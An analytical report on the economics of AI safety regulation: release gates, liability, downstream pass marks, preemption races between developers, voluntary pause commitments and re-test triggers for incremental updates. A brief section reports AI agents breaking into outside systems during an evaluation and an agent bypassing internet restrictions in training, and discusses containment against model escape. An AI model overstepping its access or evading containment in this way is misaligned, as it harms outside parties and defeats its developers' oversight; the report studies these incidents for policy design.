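*μ* = *κ*(*α*Λ*N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)),

up to a maximum of *κ*. Here Λ is the expected future gain from the information, per user, divided by the immediate net loss from one more participant. A developer follows the same formula with a higher value of Λ, because it leaves out most of the harm and may also be too optimistic about the results.

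If *α* is one half, doubling Λ quadruples the sample. In an invented example with a population of one million, *κ* = 100,000 and Λ = 0.1, society would want 25,000 participants and accept a 50% chance of learning nothing. A developer with Λ = 0.2 would want 100,000. Limiting the sample to 25,000 corrects the difference, because the developer enrolls as many participants as it is allowed.

The test requirement works here because it covers every choice that the developer has left. Its success has little to do with release being an all-or-nothing decision. The size of the test sample is not all-or-nothing, and the developer would choose the wrong size if the regulator did not set it. In the 2023 version, the regulator also controlled testing and release, but not novelty, and that was enough for the policy to fall short.

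To set the sample size, the regulator must also estimate the algorithm's value to users, its harm to everybody else and how quickly a test would reveal that harm. If it misjudged any of these, it would impose the wrong sample size on a developer that might have chosen a better one.

A newer version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, May 2026 preprint, not peer reviewed), keeps the two-stage gate, which still works when developers suffer none of the harm themselves. If a release cannot be reversed, there is no second stage, and the regulator allows algorithms whose expected benefits at least equal their expected harm. The paper also cites Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as an example of a company limiting access in order to learn about risks.

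But it does not bring back the choice of novelty. The later versions are the better guide for a developer with a finished model, but the problem in the 2023 version remains for a developer deciding what to build next.

### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

In the two later versions, the main argument for gates over liability is that developers and society may disagree about how dangerous an algorithm is. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10. Society expects it to cause harm of 12, while the developer expects only 6. Even if the developer must pay for all the harm, it expects a profit of 4 and releases the algorithm. By society's estimate, the harm exceeds the earnings by 2. A developer that expects no harm will release the algorithm however much it would have to pay for any harm afterwards.

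A tax charged before release could use the regulator's estimate instead. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that the tax must also correct for the developer's beliefs about the harm it will suffer and about what a test is likely to show. The regulator can't observe these beliefs. If it asked, developers would have a reason to overstate their pessimism, because pessimists would pay less tax.

The best tax with a fixed rate per user can still produce the right release decision after a test, by charging nothing if the algorithm is beneficial and taking all the revenue if it is harmful. It is less effective at getting developers to choose the right test size, because a single rate suits developers with average beliefs and is wrong for most others. A tax that confiscated the revenue of any developer that did not use the right sample would work as well as the two-stage gate, but would be hard to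 distinguish from a gate.

The ranking also depends on whose estimate is right. Guerreiro and colleagues judge every outcome by society's beliefs, so they assume that an optimistic developer is mistaken. If the harm in the example were actually 6, the gate would block a release worth 4. In the 2026 version, they accept that liability may work better where developers know much more than regulators, disagreement is limited and courts can enforce payment. They link this case to the American preference for liability, and the opposite case to the European Union's use of bans and controlled trials.

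Limited liability causes more problems in the later versions, where tests reduce uncertainty without removing it, than in the first. An algorithm that has been tested can still do more harm than the developer could pay for. The developer ignores any harm beyond that amount, so its release decision can be wrong even after a test. Limited liability does not affect the two-stage gate, which does not rely on anyone paying.

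If users overlook harm to themselves, perhaps because the model manipulates them, the price stays high and the developer's choice moves further from society's. The regulator can still reach the best outcome by controlling both the test and the release.

### When only the last firm faces the pass mark

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show that a pass mark that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

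In the simplest version of their model, a base developer first brings an AI system to some level of safety, and a specialist can then raise it. The product earns revenue in proportion to its final safety, and the two firms agree beforehand how to share the revenue. Each firm pays for its own safety work, which costs the square of the amount of safety it adds, multiplied by a cost coefficient. If either firm abandons the project, both get nothing.

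Suppose the product earns 2 for each unit of final safety, the two firms split this equally, and both cost coefficients are 1. Each firm then receives 1 per unit of final safety. Adding *x* units costs a firm *x*², so its marginal cost is 2*x*, and it stops at 0.5, where marginal cost reaches 1. Final safety is 1, and each firm makes a profit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

Now suppose the regulator sets a pass mark of 0.8 for the final product, whose safety is already 1. If the base developer does nothing, the specialist will still raise safety from 0 to 0.8, because the work costs it 0.64 and its share of the revenue is 0.8, leaving a profit of 0.16. The base developer also receives 0.8 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.75 it earned before. It therefore stops its safety work, and the final product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

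The pass mark let the base developer supply nothing because it guaranteed that the specialist would do the work. Without the pass mark, if the base developer had supplied nothing, the specialist would have stopped at 0.5 and the base developer's revenue would have fallen to 0.5.

| Pass mark | Base developer's safety work | Final safety | Base developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
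| None | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 for the specialist | 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 1.2 for the specialist | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 for the base developer and 1.2 for the specialist | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

In this example, safety falls only if the specialist's pass mark is between 0.75 and 1. Below 0.75, the base developer earns more by continuing its own work. A mark above 1 raises safety, but the base developer leaves as much of the work as it can to the specialist. With a mark of 1.2, it does just enough to keep the specialist from abandoning the project.

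Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both firms get some of the revenue, there is a downstream pass mark that reduces safety. The range of such marks is wider when the base developer has a larger share. They also simulate products that differ in both safety and performance. In one simulation with three specialists, a downstream pass mark reduced total safety and safety in two of the three areas of use.

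The proposed remedy is a separate pass mark for each firm. With marks of 0.6 and 1.2, neither firm can leave its share of the work to the other, and both earn more than they did without regulation. Both gain because, without a rule, each does too little work, since it pays for all its own work but receives only half of the revenue that work creates. The firms would earn most with marks of 1 and 2, when each would make a profit of 1. A developer may therefore have a commercial reason to call for safety regulation, since the rule also binds its partner.

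Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that supplies several competing firms and finds instead that neither a pass mark for the firms nor one for the provider reduces safety investment. If the firms would exceed their mark anyway, it changes nothing. A stricter mark for the firms leads the provider to invest at least as much as before.

Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simple cost function and its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. Safety investment in Tsoy's model means collecting more training data, which makes accidents rarer but with diminishing returns. The timing of the bargaining also seems important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firms agree on shares of revenue before either does any safety work, whereas in Tsoy's they negotiate the provider's fee after the provider has invested. A provider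 that has neglected safety then receives a lower fee, because its product is worth less to customers, who must do more work to meet the safety standard.

A small change to the earlier example supports this explanation. Suppose that, after the base developer has done its work, the two firms agree on a fixed fee that splits equally whatever profit the specialist can make from the model. Without a pass mark, the base developer still supplies 0.5, but the specialist now adds 1 because it keeps all the revenue from further improvements. A pass mark of 0.8, or even 1.4, leaves final safety at 1.5. With a mark of 1.6, the base developer supplies slightly more, about 0.53. Costs are the same as before, so changing the timing and form of the payment is enough to remove the backfiring effect in this case.

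Which model fits better probably depends on the contract. A long-term agreement to share revenue resembles the first, while a price negotiated for a finished AI model resembles the second. Both papers are theoretical, and Tsoy assumes that the regulator enforces the rules perfectly. In Tsoy's model, stricter rules also reduce profits and may lead firms to stop using the AI model or the provider to leave the market.

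Neither model deals well with the harm that matters most for release gates, which is harm that firms don't profit from preventing. In both, safety earns money, either because buyers pay for it or because accidents are costly to the firms. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. If buyers don't care about a risk to strangers, the base developer has no reason to do safety work even without a pass mark, so a downstream mark can't discourage it. The mark can still lead the firms to divide the work inefficiently. With the costs in the example, the specialist would pay 4 to reach a safety level of 2 alone, whereas the two firms could reach it together for a total of 2.

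### Harm that needs no release

A safety test before release rests on the assumption that a model does no harm until the developer releases it, but events in 2026 cast doubt on this. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to METR, which investigated the incident. The unauthorised actions in the British AI Security Institute's tests happened the same month. In September, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

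In each of these cases, the harm or risk arose while the developer or tester was running the model, not while a customer was using a newly released product. A rule about release would not have applied until later.

Suppose training and testing a model costs the developer 10, and the model has an even chance of passing the release test. A release would earn the developer 100 and harm nobody. The developer expects a profit of 40 from the whole project, so it goes ahead. If training and testing also expose outsiders to an expected harm of 60, society expects to lose 20.

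Now suppose training is over and the model has passed. Any harm it did earlier can't be undone, just as the money spent on training can't be recovered, and society gains 100 from its release. Approving the release is right in every such case, even though society would have been better off if the developer had never started training. Aligning the developer's release decision with social welfare therefore doesn't align its decision to train.

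Developers can vary how strictly they contain a model, that is, keep it from reaching outside systems. They can restrict its internet access more tightly, run fewer copies at once, or have more staff watch them. If the release test measures only what the finished model does, better containment doesn't help a developer pass. The developer still has some reason to invest in containment, because an escape can damage its reputation or lead the government to intervene, but those losses reflect only part of the harm an escape does to others.

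Testing can then cause harm itself. In the earlier example of a noisy test with five free tries, a developer with revenue of 20 needed about 2.4 tries on average and produced an average social payoff of 10.6. If each try exposed outsiders to an expected harm of 2, the social payoff would fall to about 5.7. A regulator that demands more tests of dangerous abilities should therefore also consider where and how the developer runs them.

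In the models by Guerreiro and colleagues, a test can cause harm, but the harm is assumed to grow with the number of participants. A small enough test is then almost harmless, and some testing is always worthwhile when immediate release is too risky. The July incident does not fit this assumption, because an AI model can attack an outside system even when no member of the public has access to the model.

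According to a footnote in the paper, if a test had a fixed cost, some algorithms would be neither released nor tested, and the developer and the planner would disagree about which ones. External harm from testing would widen this disagreement. Suppose a test, however small, exposes outsiders to an expected harm of 5 and has a 10 percent chance of showing that a model worth 40 to society is safe to release. The expected gain is 4, so society is better off with no test and no release. A developer that bears none of the harm may still want to run the test.

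Internal use raises a similar problem. A company can use an unreleased model to write software or do research, so a model that fails the release test may remain in operation for years. In the simple case at the start, holding a model back was worth zero to everyone. With internal use, a developer may find a model worth building even if it never expects to release it, and if that use exposes outsiders to harm, a failed test does not end the harm.

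### Moving the gate to training

In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. For a training run, the setting is the developer's own computers and networks, so the evidence would have to cover containment as well as the model's abilities.

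Such a rule puts the yes-or-no decision before at least some of the harm. In the example with an expected harm of 60, a regulator who knew the figures would not let the project start, but under a release gate the regulator could only approve or reject the result. A training gate also gives the developer a reason to improve containment, because the developer could lose the whole run if containment is weak.

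A developer would do little more containment work than it needed to continue a run, as with a release gate. It would also continue any run it still expected to profit from, even if the remaining harm to others exceeded that profit.

A developer also has less to lose from being stopped at an early stage. Suppose a developer halfway through training must spend another 30 to finish, and has an even chance of earning 100 from a release. Its expected profit from continuing is 20, so it would spend at most 20 on extra safety work to satisfy a training gate. Once the model is finished and would earn 100 if released, the developer would spend up to 100 to be sure of passing the release test. An early gate will therefore lead more developers to abandon a project instead of making it safer. This is sometimes better, because stopping a model that would have failed anyway saves the remaining 30.

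A release test examines the model the developer has built, but a decision halfway through training depends partly on a forecast of what the model will be able to do later. The forecast adds error, which makes it harder to set a threshold that stops dangerous training runs without also stopping many harmless ones.

In principle, an early gate could address the problem of novelty. In the example with seven households, a rule against building anything with a novelty above 1 would lead the developer to choose exactly 1. But the regulator would have to compare the benefits and risks of an approach nobody had tried. It would also have to measure novelty, which is straightforward in a theoretical model but much harder in a laboratory, where a new training method may be unusual in some ways and familiar in others.

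Who judges the safety case matters as much as its timing. A developer that underestimates a risk will probably write an optimistic case, and if it approves its own case, the same optimism will affect the decision. The two-stage gate avoids this in theory because the regulator uses its own estimate of the risk. Because a safety case is an argument rather than a score, competent reviewers may also disagree about the same case, and the developer can't know in advance exactly how much evidence will be enough.

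Existing arrangements leave most of these decisions to companies. The voluntary American practices cover training runs, but each organisation's leadership decides whether to proceed. The American AI Security Act would apply only before a release, which may be too late to prevent harm during training. The commerce secretary's power under the FRONTIER Act to suspend development could stop a run that has visibly gone wrong, but it would not require the developer to show beforehand that the run is safe.

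## Competition between developers

If the first company to release a model wins most of the customers, each developer has a reason to release early, before its rival does. Economists call this kind of early release preemption. Safety work takes time, so preemption can make a model more dangerous, even if its developer would have preferred to keep working on it.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms choosing when to adopt a new technology. If one firm plans to adopt on a certain date, the other can gain the advantage of being first by adopting slightly earlier. The first firm foresees this and chooses an earlier date, which gives the other a reason to do the same. This stops only when the date is so early that leading is no more profitable than following. However, Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the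 gain from being first is small enough, both firms may adopt late, which is the best outcome for the two of them.

### A race to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI developers. The paper is a preliminary preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and some of its conclusions do not follow from its formulas, but the basic model is useful.

Two firms start developing at time 0, and each chooses when to release. After a development time of *t*, a model has a quality of 1 − e^(−*t*), which rises quickly at first and then approaches 1. A release does external harm of (1 − quality)², so better models are also safer. A firm earns its model's quality multiplied by its market share, and money loses value at a rate of 0.1 per unit of time. The first firm to release gets 60 percent of the market and the second gets 40 percent. If they release together,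 they split it equally. (Qi's own numerical example gives the first firm 70 percent.)

A firm without a rival would wait until quality grows by less than 10 percent per unit of time. This happens at *t* = ln 11, or about 2.40, when quality is 0.91.

A firm with a rival can always let the other go first, then release at 2.40 and take 40 percent of the market, which is worth 0.286. Releasing first at time *t* is worth 0.6e^(−0.1*t*)(1 − e^(−*t*)), which reaches 0.286 at about *t* = 0.72. Each firm would rather be second before that time and first after it, so the first release comes at 0.72, with a quality of only 0.51.

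A planner acting for society values each release at half the model's quality minus the harm, discounted in the same way. The planner would have both firms wait until *t* = ln 14, or about 2.64, when quality is 0.93.

Qi concludes that both firms release at 0.72, but this can't be an equilibrium because each would earn 0.238 by releasing alongside the other and 0.286 by waiting until 2.40. One firm should therefore release at 0.72 and the other at 2.40. Society still gets only about half of what it would under the planner.

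Most of this loss comes from preemption, because a firm without a rival waits almost as long as the planner would like. The firm ignores the harm, but it waits in order to sell a better product, and in this model better products are safer. The result also depends on harm being fairly small. If harm counted 100 times as much, the planner would wait until 4.26, and releasing two models at 2.40 would cause more harm than benefit.

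The first release is much lower in quality when being first wins a larger share of the market. Its quality is 0.65 if the leader gets 55 percent of the market, 0.32 at 70 percent, and 0.08 at 90 percent.

### Pass marks, taxes and mandatory waits

If a regulator sets a pass mark of 0.93, the planner's preferred quality, for both firms, neither can release before date 2.64. After that date, the loss from waiting exceeds the gain from higher quality, so both firms release as soon as they pass, and society gets the best outcome available in the model.

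The firms race in small steps, each releasing slightly earlier than the other. A pass-or-fail rule ends this race because a model slightly below the pass mark can't be released. Each firm also earns about 25 percent more, 0.357 instead of 0.286.

The table compares this rule with others. The figures come from Qi's formulas, with one firm leading and the other following wherever that yields a higher payoff than releasing together.

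| Rule | First release | Quality of first model | Second release | Social payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.51 | 2.40 | 0.368 |
| Tax on harm | 1.05 | 0.65 | 2.54 | 0.533 |
| Wait of 0.5 after submission | 1.22 | 0.51 | 2.90 | 0.350 |
| Pass mark of 0.93 for one firm | 2.40 | 0.91 | 2.64 | 0.704 |
| Pass mark of 0.93 for both firms | 2.64 | 0.93 | 2.64 | 0.705 |

The tax equals the harm multiplied by the firm's market share. It makes a poor model less profitable, but the firms still race because whoever releases first still gets the larger market share. A tax on harm was enough for a single developer, but a pass mark has an advantage over it when there is a rival.

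Qi considers a mandatory wait between submitting a finished model and releasing it, during which the firm can't improve the model. Qi argues that firms will submit earlier to make up for the wait. With a wait of 0.5, they would submit at time 0.22 instead of 0.72, and the quality of the released model would fall from 0.51 to about 0.20.

This does not follow from the model. The wait delays the leader's and the follower's revenue by the same amount, so it reduces both by about 5 percent and does not change when they are equal. In this example, the firms would still submit at 0.72, and the wait would only delay the first AI model's release to 1.22, without changing its quality.

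A wait could lower quality if a firm had to meet a fixed date. Suppose a foreign rival is exempt from the wait and will release at time 0.72 whatever happens. To release first, the regulated firm would have to submit a model of quality 0.20 by time 0.22. If the leader gets 60 percent of the market, the firm would earn 0.11 by leading and 0.27 by following, so it would follow. If the leader gets 90 percent, the firm would earn 0.16 by leading and 0.07 by following, so it would submit the worse model.

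Qi expects a waiting period to improve quality if firms may keep developing their models during it. But a firm could then submit an unfinished model at 0.22, keep working on it and release it at 0.72, just as it would have without the rule. A waiting period seems useful mainly if someone examines the model in that time and can stop its release. The 30-day review in the proposed American AI Security Act would provide for both, so the case against waiting periods does not directly apply to it. The review would still need a rule about changes made to the model after submission.

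### What the pass mark has to get right

The common pass mark works in Qi's model because firms choose only when to release. Every release in the model becomes worthwhile for society if the firm waits long enough, so a pass mark for quality is enough to align the timing. If firms also had to decide whether to release a model at all, a pass mark would not align that decision, as in the example of a single developer.

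The assumption that better models are safer is also doubtful. Longer development can make a model more reliable and better at refusing dangerous requests, but it can also make it better at breaking into computer networks. Suppose harm were 0.6 times the square of quality, so that more capable models did more harm. Before discounting, a release at a quality of 0.51 would be worth about 0.10 to society, while one at 0.93 would lose 0.05, so a minimum quality of 0.93 would make things worse. The test would have to measure safety separately from capability, and a firm in a race would then have a reason to do just enough safety work to pass and spend the rest of its time on capability.

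At least with these figures, the regulator does not need to know the best mark exactly. A mark of 0.8 gives a social payoff of 0.61 and a mark of 0.99 gives 0.62, compared with 0.705 at the best mark. Defining the mark may be harder than choosing its level. Qi notes that the European Union has repeatedly been late in agreeing on technical standards for its AI Act. Qi also notes that a standard nobody can define precisely may work as a delay instead of a test of quality.

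When there are only two firms, holding just one of them to the safety test removes almost all of the damage from the race. Suppose one firm must reach a pass mark of 0.93 and the other is exempt. The exempt firm knows that its rival cannot overtake it before time 2.64, so it waits until time 2.40 to release. The restrained firm loses almost nothing, earning 0.285 instead of 0.286, because in a race the leader earns no more than the follower.

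The result is quite different with three firms. Suppose the first gets 60 percent of the market and the other two get 20 percent each. Without a rule, the first release comes at about 0.28, with a quality of 0.25. If one firm must reach 0.93, the other two still race against each other, and the timing and quality of the first release don't change. A pass mark therefore does little good if it leaves out two strong rivals, as could happen if it applies in only one country.

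Qi concludes that more competitors always lead to earlier release, which would put antitrust policy in conflict with safety. This conclusion depends on the assumption that all the later firms get equal shares. *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games* (Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler, 2014) studies races with any number of firms in which each additional investor reduces the profits of those already in the market. If being second is much better than being third, firms race for second place. That race can start so early that a brief lead is no longer worth the extra cost, so the first two firms invest at the same time.

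Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler's finding also weakens Qi's evidence. Qi treats the release of four leading models in November 2025, by xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, as confirmation of the theory. But with two firms, a preemption race normally produces one early release and one late one. Races among three or more firms can produce clusters of releases, but Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler list other explanations economists have proposed for clusters, such as firms learning from each other's decisions that an investment is profitable. The dates alone don't show that any of the four companies released its model too early.

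### Releasing at an expected loss

In Qi's model, the firms ignore the harm because it falls on other people. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that firms will not necessarily be more careful even if a disaster would ruin them too. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do, and assumes that the first firm to release it takes most or all of the gains.

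Let *V* be the value of the AI system, *π* the probability that it is safe, *I* the cost of releasing it and *D* what a catastrophe would cost each of the two competitors. The second competitor gets a share *S* of the value. The leader's and the follower's expected payoffs are

*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

The follower suffers the catastrophe too, so (1 − *π*)*D* appears in both payoffs and cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better once *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)*π*], which Tan calls the preemption threshold. The size of the catastrophe does not affect this threshold.

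Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive if its opponent also holds back. Waiting does not protect a developer whose rival releases an unsafe system.

A release is profitable in itself only if *L* is positive, which requires *V* to exceed [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/[(1 − *S*)*π*]. Tan calls this value the survival threshold. Tan calls the range between it and the preemption threshold the "suicide region", where each competitor would rather release first than let the other do so, although it expects a loss from releasing. A worse catastrophe makes this region larger, because the survival threshold rises with *D* while the preemption threshold stays the same.

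To illustrate the size of the gap, suppose a system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, release costs 8, a catastrophe costs each competitor 100, and the follower gets nothing. The preemption threshold is then 10 and the survival threshold is 35. Because a catastrophe would hurt both competitors, they would gain jointly from a release only if *V* were at least 60.

| Value of the system | If the rival is about to release | If the rival will wait | Best for the two together |
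|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| 10 to 35 | Release first | Wait | Wait |
| 35 to 60 | Release first | Release | Wait |
| Above 60 | Release first | Release | Release |

At a value of 20, for example, the leader expects to lose 12 and the follower 20. If neither releases, both get zero. Each therefore releases only because it expects the other to. Tan's assumption that the rival will race is a strong one, because two competitors that trusted each other to wait would both have good reason to wait. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon found that restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first. In that report, the competitors choose between racing and restraint before the race begins.

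Between 10 and 35, neither competitor wants to release alone, so a gate only has to assure each that the other can't release. That removes the reason to race without changing anyone's payoff. Between 35 and 60, each would release even if its rival were certain to wait, so the gate needs the power to stop a developer that is determined to release.

Reliable information about a rival can have a similar effect to a gate in the lower range. Tan expects that a leader will stop racing if it knows its rival is far from having a system, and will then consider only whether release is profitable. But if the rival learns that the leader is about to release, it may rush out an unsafe system.

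As with a single developer, a perfect gate would have to depend on the system's value. In the example, the two competitors together gain from releasing a system worth 20 only if it is at least 94.5 percent likely to be safe. For a system worth 40, 86.7 percent is enough. These figures count only the effects on the two competitors. If a catastrophe also did 800 worth of harm to other people, a system that was 80 percent likely to be safe would have to be worth 260 instead of 60 to justify its release.

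Developers that consider themselves safer than their rivals have an extra reason to race. Suppose a developer believes its own system is 85 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 80 percent. It then expects releasing first to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, and its preemption threshold falls from 10 to about 3.5. If both developers believe this about each other, both will hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong.

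### Deposits, shared profits and a safety fund

Tan proposes making the leader alone liable for a catastrophe. If the leader had to pay an extra 2*D* when its system turned out to be unsafe, the preemption threshold would rise from 10 to 60 in the example. No company could pay that much after a global catastrophe, so Tan suggests a deposit that the developer forfeits if it releases a system without independent safety certification, even if no harm follows.

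This deposit works as a penalty for bypassing a gate, and it can be smaller than the amount Tan's formula gives. Under the formula, the leader pays only if the system is unsafe, which happens 20 percent of the time in the example, so the deposit has to be 200. If the leader is certain to lose the deposit by releasing without a certificate, 40 is enough.

Tan also proposes sharing the profits. If the follower received about 42 percent of the system's value, the preemption threshold would again be 60. Tan calculates that this share must increase with the harm a catastrophe would cause, so a fixed share would be too small for the most dangerous systems.

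Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a remedy in which an intermediary would arrange deals for AI companies to share computing power, data or research, without a government forcing anyone to take part. The intermediary would charge a fee for each deal and spend the money on AI safety research. As this research made systems safer, the survival threshold would fall until it met the preemption threshold. Tan's paper misstates the condition for the region between these thresholds to exist, and Kapelko corrects it: (1 − *π*)*D* must exceed *IS*/(1 − 2*S*).

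The condition shows how much the fund would have to achieve. With the figures above and a follower's share of 10 percent, the region disappears only when the system is at least 99 percent likely to be safe. With a share of 1 percent, the required probability is 99.92 percent. If the follower gets nothing, the region remains as long as there is any risk, so Kapelko's proof assumes that the follower gets something.

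The scheme also assumes a steady flow of deals and a fee that companies find cheaper than arranging the deals themselves. The deals speed up development, so the fee has to cover the added risk. The most doubtful assumption is that the research improves safety without making AI systems much more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the benefit goes to capability, a larger fund can't solve the problem. In a stricter version of the model, even a small benefit to capability means the fund eventually does worse as it grows. The fund must also finish its work before a company reaches the preemption threshold, and nothing in the scheme stops a company that gets there first.

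### When voluntary restraint lasts

Even without a regulator, developers could in principle agree to delay their releases. This is hard in a single race, because each developer gains by releasing slightly before the others. But developers release new models repeatedly, so one that breaks an agreement now may lose from it later.

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses figures from Qi's model to illustrate when this is enough. Suppose two firms agree to wait until 2.64 to release each new generation of models, and each earns 0.357 per generation. A firm that breaks the agreement can release alone at 2.40 and earn 0.429, a gain of about 0.07. If the agreement then collapses and the firms race in every later generation, each earns 0.286, a loss of about 0.07 per generation. A firm does better by keeping the agreement if it values earnings from the next generation at least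 about half as much as earnings from the present one.

An agreement is harder to sustain with more firms, because each firm's share under it is smaller, so each has more to gain by breaking it and less to lose afterwards. With three firms, firms must value the next generation about two-thirds as much as the present one, and with five, about 80 percent as much.

The agreement is also harder to sustain when one generation is especially valuable. If the present generation is worth five times as much to two firms as each later one, the required weight rises from about 51 to 84 percent. If a company believes that the next release will decide the contest, later punishment can't deter it. Tan has this situation in mind, and restraint would probably be most valuable in it.

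Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of model. They simulated a population of developers that copy successful strategies. Some always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. A developer that ignores safety moves faster, but it risks losing its gains in a disaster or being caught and earning nothing that round.

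In long races, the safe and the conditional strategies usually win, unless both the risk of disaster and the chance of being caught are low. In short races for a large prize, the unsafe strategy often wins, because a developer using the conditional strategy, which copies a rival's unsafe behaviour, responds too late. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, for example, the safe strategies win only if the risk of disaster is above 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, the unsafe strategy spreads even though all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe.

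Han and colleagues find that below 33 percent, unsafe development is better for the developers as a group and regulation would reduce welfare. This finding does not extend to harm to outsiders, because Han and colleagues measure welfare as the developers' average payoff. They also consider disasters that affect several competitors, but they do not count losses to everyone else.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

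Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known voluntary gate of this kind. The company had committed to stop training more capable models, or to delay their release, if its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. It dropped the commitment in February 2026. According to Qi, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rivals carried on.

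Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, relies instead on safety roadmaps and published risk reports (Anthropic, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The model does not quite support Qi's claim that the change directly confirms that competition makes restraint by one company impossible to sustain. With a single rival, restraint by one firm delays the first release from 0.72 to 2.40, and that firm loses almost nothing. Kaplan's argument is much stronger if there are at least two other companies at the frontier, which is closer to the actual market, because they will race each other whatever Anthropic does.

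Holding back probably hurts a developer more than it does in the model, where a firm that releases late still gets its full share as a follower. A real company that stops for a year may lose staff, investors and customers, and therefore some of its influence over how the industry handles safety.

There are still good objections to dropping the commitment to pause. A company that pauses does not itself release a model it considers unsafe. If that model would add a danger that rival models do not already pose, the pause prevents harm even though rivals continue. A pause can also give other companies a reason to wait if they have made their own restraint depend on it. If the company drops its commitment, they can no longer count on it to pause.

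A promise to pause only with a significant lead has a further weakness, because it does not apply when the companies are close together, which is when preemption does the most damage. A company that is far ahead has little to fear from preemption and can wait even if it has promised nothing. For instance, if its rival could not release anything before *t* = 1.5, the leader in Qi's model would wait until just before then and reach a quality of 0.78. The promise still helps if the leader would otherwise ignore harm to other people.

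A company could also keep a safety requirement but relax it once a rival releases a comparable model without similar safeguards. This resembles the conditional strategy in the model by Han and colleagues, and it can support restraint because a rival that releases without safeguards knows it will soon lose its advantage. But if a company wrongly concludes that a rival's model is unprotected and relaxes its own safeguards, other companies may relax theirs in response, until everyone's safeguards are as weak as the least careful developer's. An independent check of the rival's safeguards would reduce this danger, as would a limit on how far the company may lower its own.

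Qi's analysis of voluntary commitments points to a more basic problem, which is that a commitment delays release only if others can see when a company breaks it and the company suffers for doing so. If a company can change its promise whenever keeping it becomes a disadvantage, its rivals should expect it to do so, and the race continues as if nobody had promised anything. Anthropic's change was public, so its rivals at least know about it. A requirement that a company can't revise by itself, such as a legal pass mark or a deposit held by a third party, would give its rivals more reason to wait.

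## Capability added in small steps

A developer in a race can ship a series of updates, each slightly more capable than the last, instead of one big release. Many AI products change every few weeks, whereas the earlier examples assumed that a developer finishes and tests a model once. A gate for a frequently updated product needs a re-test trigger, the size of change that requires the developer to test the model again. If the trigger is badly designed, a developer can use small updates to reach a level of capability that the gate would have blocked in a single release.

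### Where the measuring starts

Suppose a regulator measures capability in points and requires a new test after any change of 10 points or more. A developer releases ten updates that each add 9 points. If the regulator compares each update with the version just before it, none of the ten needs a test, and the model ends up 90 points above the last version anyone tested.

If the regulator compares each update with the last tested version, the first update still needs no test, but the second brings the total to 18 points and requires one. The count then starts again, so the developer has to test every second update, for five tests in all. The model on the market is always less than 10 points above a tested one. A developer that makes one large change has to test it under either rule.

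The difference grows faster if the trigger is a ratio. Suppose a developer must re-test its model after a fourfold increase in the computing power behind it. Ten updates that each multiplied the computing power by 3.6 would increase it about 366,000 times in total, but a regulator that compared each version only with the one before it would never require a test.

Someone must also decide which measure of capability the trigger uses. In the earlier example of a ten-phase cyberattack, raising a model's chance of completing each phase from 80 to 85 percent increases the share of successful attacks by 9 percentage points, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent increases that share by 25 points. A trigger based on the chance of completing a single phase would treat these two updates alike, because each raises that chance by 5 points.

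### An allowance for each update

A developer that tests every update can still raise capability too far if the test measures only the harm each update adds. In an invented example, total expected harm is *k*² when the model's capability is *k*, and an update passes if it adds no more than 5 to that harm. The test measures harm without error, and the developer always wants more capability.

With steps of 1, the first three updates add harm of 1, 3 and 5. The fourth would add 7, so it fails the test and the developer stops at *k* = 3, with total harm of 9. With steps of 0.1, an update from capability *k* adds only 0.2*k* + 0.01, so the developer can continue to *k* = 25, where total harm is 625.

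| Size of each step | Updates that pass | Final capability | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 25 | 625 |
| 0.01 | 25,000 | 250 | 62,500 |

Once the steps are small, halving their size roughly quadruples the harm at which the developer has to stop. More frequent testing doesn't help, because the developer already tests all 250 updates in the third row.

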